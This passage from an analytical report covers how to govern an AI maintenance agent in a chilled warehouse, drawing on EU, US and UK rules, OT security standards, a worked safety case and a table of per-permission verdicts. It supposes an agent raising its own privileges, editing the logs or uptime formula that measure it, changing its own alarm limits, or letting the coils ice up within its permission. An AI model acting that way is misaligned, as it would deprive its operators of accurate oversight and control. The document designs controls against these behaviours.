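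Two of the recommendations apply directly to self-affecting access. One would stop agents from changing their own privileges or delegating tasks without approval. The sentence ends with "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains", which could be read as allowing an agent to extend its own access if the extension expires and is recorded. It is safer to read the recommendation as never allowing this. The other would isolate agents so that they can't write to logs. The warehouse's add-only log doesn't quite meet this, because the agent can still add entries. The agent could instead send a message to the log machine, which would write the entry and mark it as the agent's account of events.

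The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for danger in the way parts interact. Engineers take each control action and ask four questions about it. For a defrost, the answers might be:

- **What if it doesn't happen?** Ice builds up on the coils.
- **What if it happens when it shouldn't?** At 4.7 °C, it takes the food past its limit.
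- **What if it comes too early or too late?** It may coincide with loading, when the doors are open.
- **What if it lasts too long or stops too soon?** A seven-hour defrost warms the air to 10 °C.

Some existing systems do not fit easily with this advice. The learned controller at the ENEOS chemical plant has moved its valves for years without a person approving each step, and the controllers at Fadhili also act directly. Letting a controller move two valves with ordinary protection around them arguably fits CISA's advice to limit such control. The KTH agent conflicts more clearly with the guidance, because the Five Eyes agencies list system resets among the actions that a person should approve. Schneider Electric's agents that may "initiate" corrections could follow the guidance or depart from it, depending on what they can write to. None of these operators is breaking a law by departing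 from the guidance.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act's high-risk rules require makers to design a system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Under the act, these people should also be aware of automation bias. The system must keep automatic logs and withstand errors, faults and attacks, and makers can use backup systems to help it do so. An organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

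For critical infrastructure, these rules cover AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. A power plant or a large data centre may therefore be covered, but a chilled warehouse probably is not. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system in use before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly.

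An AI system counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply this to a program that makes a household gas burner more efficient. The program counts because its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even if its maker describes it as an energy saver. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to argue that an agent that can raise a battery's temperature limit is only a charging planner. Removing the agent's access to that limit would make the building safer and improve the owner's legal position.

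In July 2026, the European Union removed AI safety components in machines from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which had been due to apply to them, and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published in Social Europe, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. It objects that manufacturers will have no equivalent AI rules for such a brake until August 2028.

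The gap is partial. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the Machinery Regulation has some AI rules of its own.

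Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) says the EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, and RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business* gives the same date. A European Parliament summary says an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" technically. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn during use, which suggests that it isn't self-evolving. But an agent that rewrites its own instructions may behave quite differently after a month. Gowling WLG reads the rule broadly and says any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions will need outside certification. The question largely doesn't arise if the owner gives the agent no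 safety function.

The regulation's detailed requirements come closer than the AI Act to a rule on self-affecting access. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. This would cover a robot's battery limits if they are part of its safety functions, but not the food alarm's threshold or the uptime formula, which aren't machine safety functions.

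Changing a machine can also shift responsibility to its owner. Baker McKenzie (2025) says that anyone who modifies machinery will have to assess the risk, and anyone who modifies it substantially can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the original provider must then tell the new provider about the system's known limitations and failure modes. Any buyer can ask for the same information in a contract.

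### US and UK rules for operators

No US federal law seems to deal specifically with maintenance agents, but workplace law already restricts some of what they might do. The lockout rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires staff to physically isolate a machine from its energy source before servicing it if it could start unexpectedly. A push button or software command does not count as isolation. If a technician is working on robot 12, telling the agent to leave it alone is no substitute for disconnecting the battery.

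OSHA's process safety rule also applies to a cold store with at least 10,000 pounds of ammonia in its refrigeration system. It requires the owner to have a written procedure for managing changes to equipment, technology and operating methods. An agent that changed the refrigeration's alarm limits by itself would probably bypass that procedure. Operators of the main US electricity grid must also follow cybersecurity standards that include controls on configuration changes.

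British employers must keep work equipment safe, give staff a way to isolate it from its energy sources, and assess fire risks, including those in a charging room. Gowling WLG reports that in February 2026 the UK government signalled significant changes to machinery law, but these mainly concern companies that make, import or distribute machines.

### Gaps in the standards

Under IEC 62443, a site groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them. At the warehouse, the PLC and the battery electronics could form one zone and the agent's server another, with the gateway as the only connection. The standard also covers user accounts, least privilege and logs.

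It grades protection mainly by how skilled and well equipped an attacker is, from accidental misuse up to a determined group with large resources. An agent that uses a valid permission to raise its own alarm threshold isn't an attacker. A site could therefore defend itself well against outsiders and still run the agent on the installer's engineering account.

The robot standards deal with physical hazards. ISO 3691-4 includes braking, speed, detecting people and automatic charging, while ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the installations around them. These standards help in assessing whether a robot will stop for a person in the aisle, but they offer little guidance on a program that manages the whole fleet, or on whether that program should be able to edit the score that measures its work.

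CISA lists the lack of AI standards for OT as a problem, because the existing international standards mostly suit office IT. NIST proposed security controls for single agents and groups of agents in 2025, and began a wider programme on agent standards in early 2026. That work concentrates on agents' identities, permissions and resistance to attack. NIST does not yet seem to have finished a standard for agents that operate physical equipment.

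### Building a safety case

No document in the table specifies which permissions the warehouse owner should grant, so somebody has to argue for each one. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A good case also lists its defeaters, which are facts that would make the argument fail.

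Without defeaters (reasons its argument might be wrong), a safety case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Suppose the warehouse owner claims that the agent can choose setpoints from 2 °C to 4 °C without putting the food at risk.

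| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't set a dangerous temperature | The gateway refuses every out-of-range command in a test | Another route to the PLC, such as an editable script |
| If the normal controls fail, a separate thermostat starts the compressor in time | A technician warms the thermostat's sensor and times the restart | The sensor hangs in the wrong place, or the restart takes longer than 15 minutes |
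| If the compressor trips, a technician can restart it in time | A timed drill at night | The alarm sounds too late |

The last defeater is true. The alarm sounds at 5 °C, and at night a technician takes 45 minutes to arrive, by which time the air has warmed to 5.75 °C. The separate thermostat calls a technician at 4.75 °C, only 15 minutes before the alarm would sound.

The site needs an earlier warning. It could call the technician if the air is still warming 20 minutes after the PLC's command to cool, which is five minutes longer than a normal restart takes. The table assumes that the compressor fails to start when the air is at the setpoint.

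| | Setpoint 4 °C | Setpoint 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Air when the new alarm sounds, after 20 minutes | 4.33 °C | 3.33 °C |
| Air when the technician arrives, after 65 minutes | 5.08 °C | 4.08 °C |
| Time to fix the fault, leaving 15 minutes for the restart | None | 40 minutes |

So letting the agent choose 4 °C is reasonable by day, when technicians are in the building, but not at night. A night limit of 3 °C solves this. It should cost little if electricity is cheaper at night, since the agent would do most of its cooling then anyway. The gateway allows changes of only 0.5 °C an hour, so the agent has to start lowering the setpoint two hours before the day shift leaves.

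The 40 minutes are still an assumption. If a drill shows that the usual repair takes an hour, the owner has to lower the night limit again or move the food sooner. The case should also name the versions of the agent, gateway and PLC program that it covers, so that nobody relies on it after one of them changes.

### A verdict on each power

The owner should refuse the installer's original request, because one account would control the process, the alarms, the logs and the batteries. For the restricted agent, the owner should decide on each permission separately.

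| Power requested | Verdict | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read data, diagnose faults and draft repair orders | Approve | It uses the reading account, which can't change equipment |
| Choose the cold-store setpoint | Approve with conditions | 2–4 °C by day, 2–3 °C at night, at most 0.5 °C an hour, and only after the new alarm works |
| Choose defrost times | Approve with conditions | Four a day, outside loading hours, through the checking program |
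| Plan charging | Approve with conditions | Charge to 50–90%, return at 20% or above; ordinary software enforces the power limit |
| Send robots to inspect equipment | Approve with conditions | Each robot keeps enough charge to return; staff count inspections weekly |
| Change robot motor settings | Approve with conditions | Two robots an hour during an open repair job; nothing that affects braking or stopping for people |
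| Restart a stalled robot | Approve with conditions | A technician checks the aisle and approves each restart |
| Order parts | Approve with conditions | A person approves anything expensive or hard to return |
| Add log entries | Approve with conditions | The log machine writes and numbers them |
| Edit or delete logs, or change the uptime formula | Refuse | These measure the agent |
| Change alarm thresholds, permissions, standing instructions or the reset script | Refuse | The agent may propose changes |
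| Change battery limits, the power budget, the backup battery or its server share | Refuse | These prevent fires or power the agent |

The defrost condition is stricter than the earlier permission, which allowed up to four defrosts a day but set no minimum. Three defrosts a day can melt 21 kg of ice, but the coils gather 24 kg, so the agent could have let the coils ice up without exceeding its permission. In drier weather the agent can propose fewer defrosts, and a technician can check the coils first.

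Whether to let the agent control charging is probably the hardest decision. The case for approval is that the worst charging schedule should only strand robots, because the battery electronics and the fire detection work without the agent. A cautious reader of the Five Eyes guidance might still say that nothing involving 40 lithium-ion batteries is low-risk. If the robot supplier can't demonstrate that the electronics reject changes from the agent's account, the owner should refuse the agent control of charging too.

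The agent should get its approved powers to act on equipment only when it reaches the testing stage for them. If the installer objects that separate accounts and a new alarm will delay the opening by a month, the warehouse can open without the agent, using the PLC's fixed setpoint and the robots' fixed charging rule.
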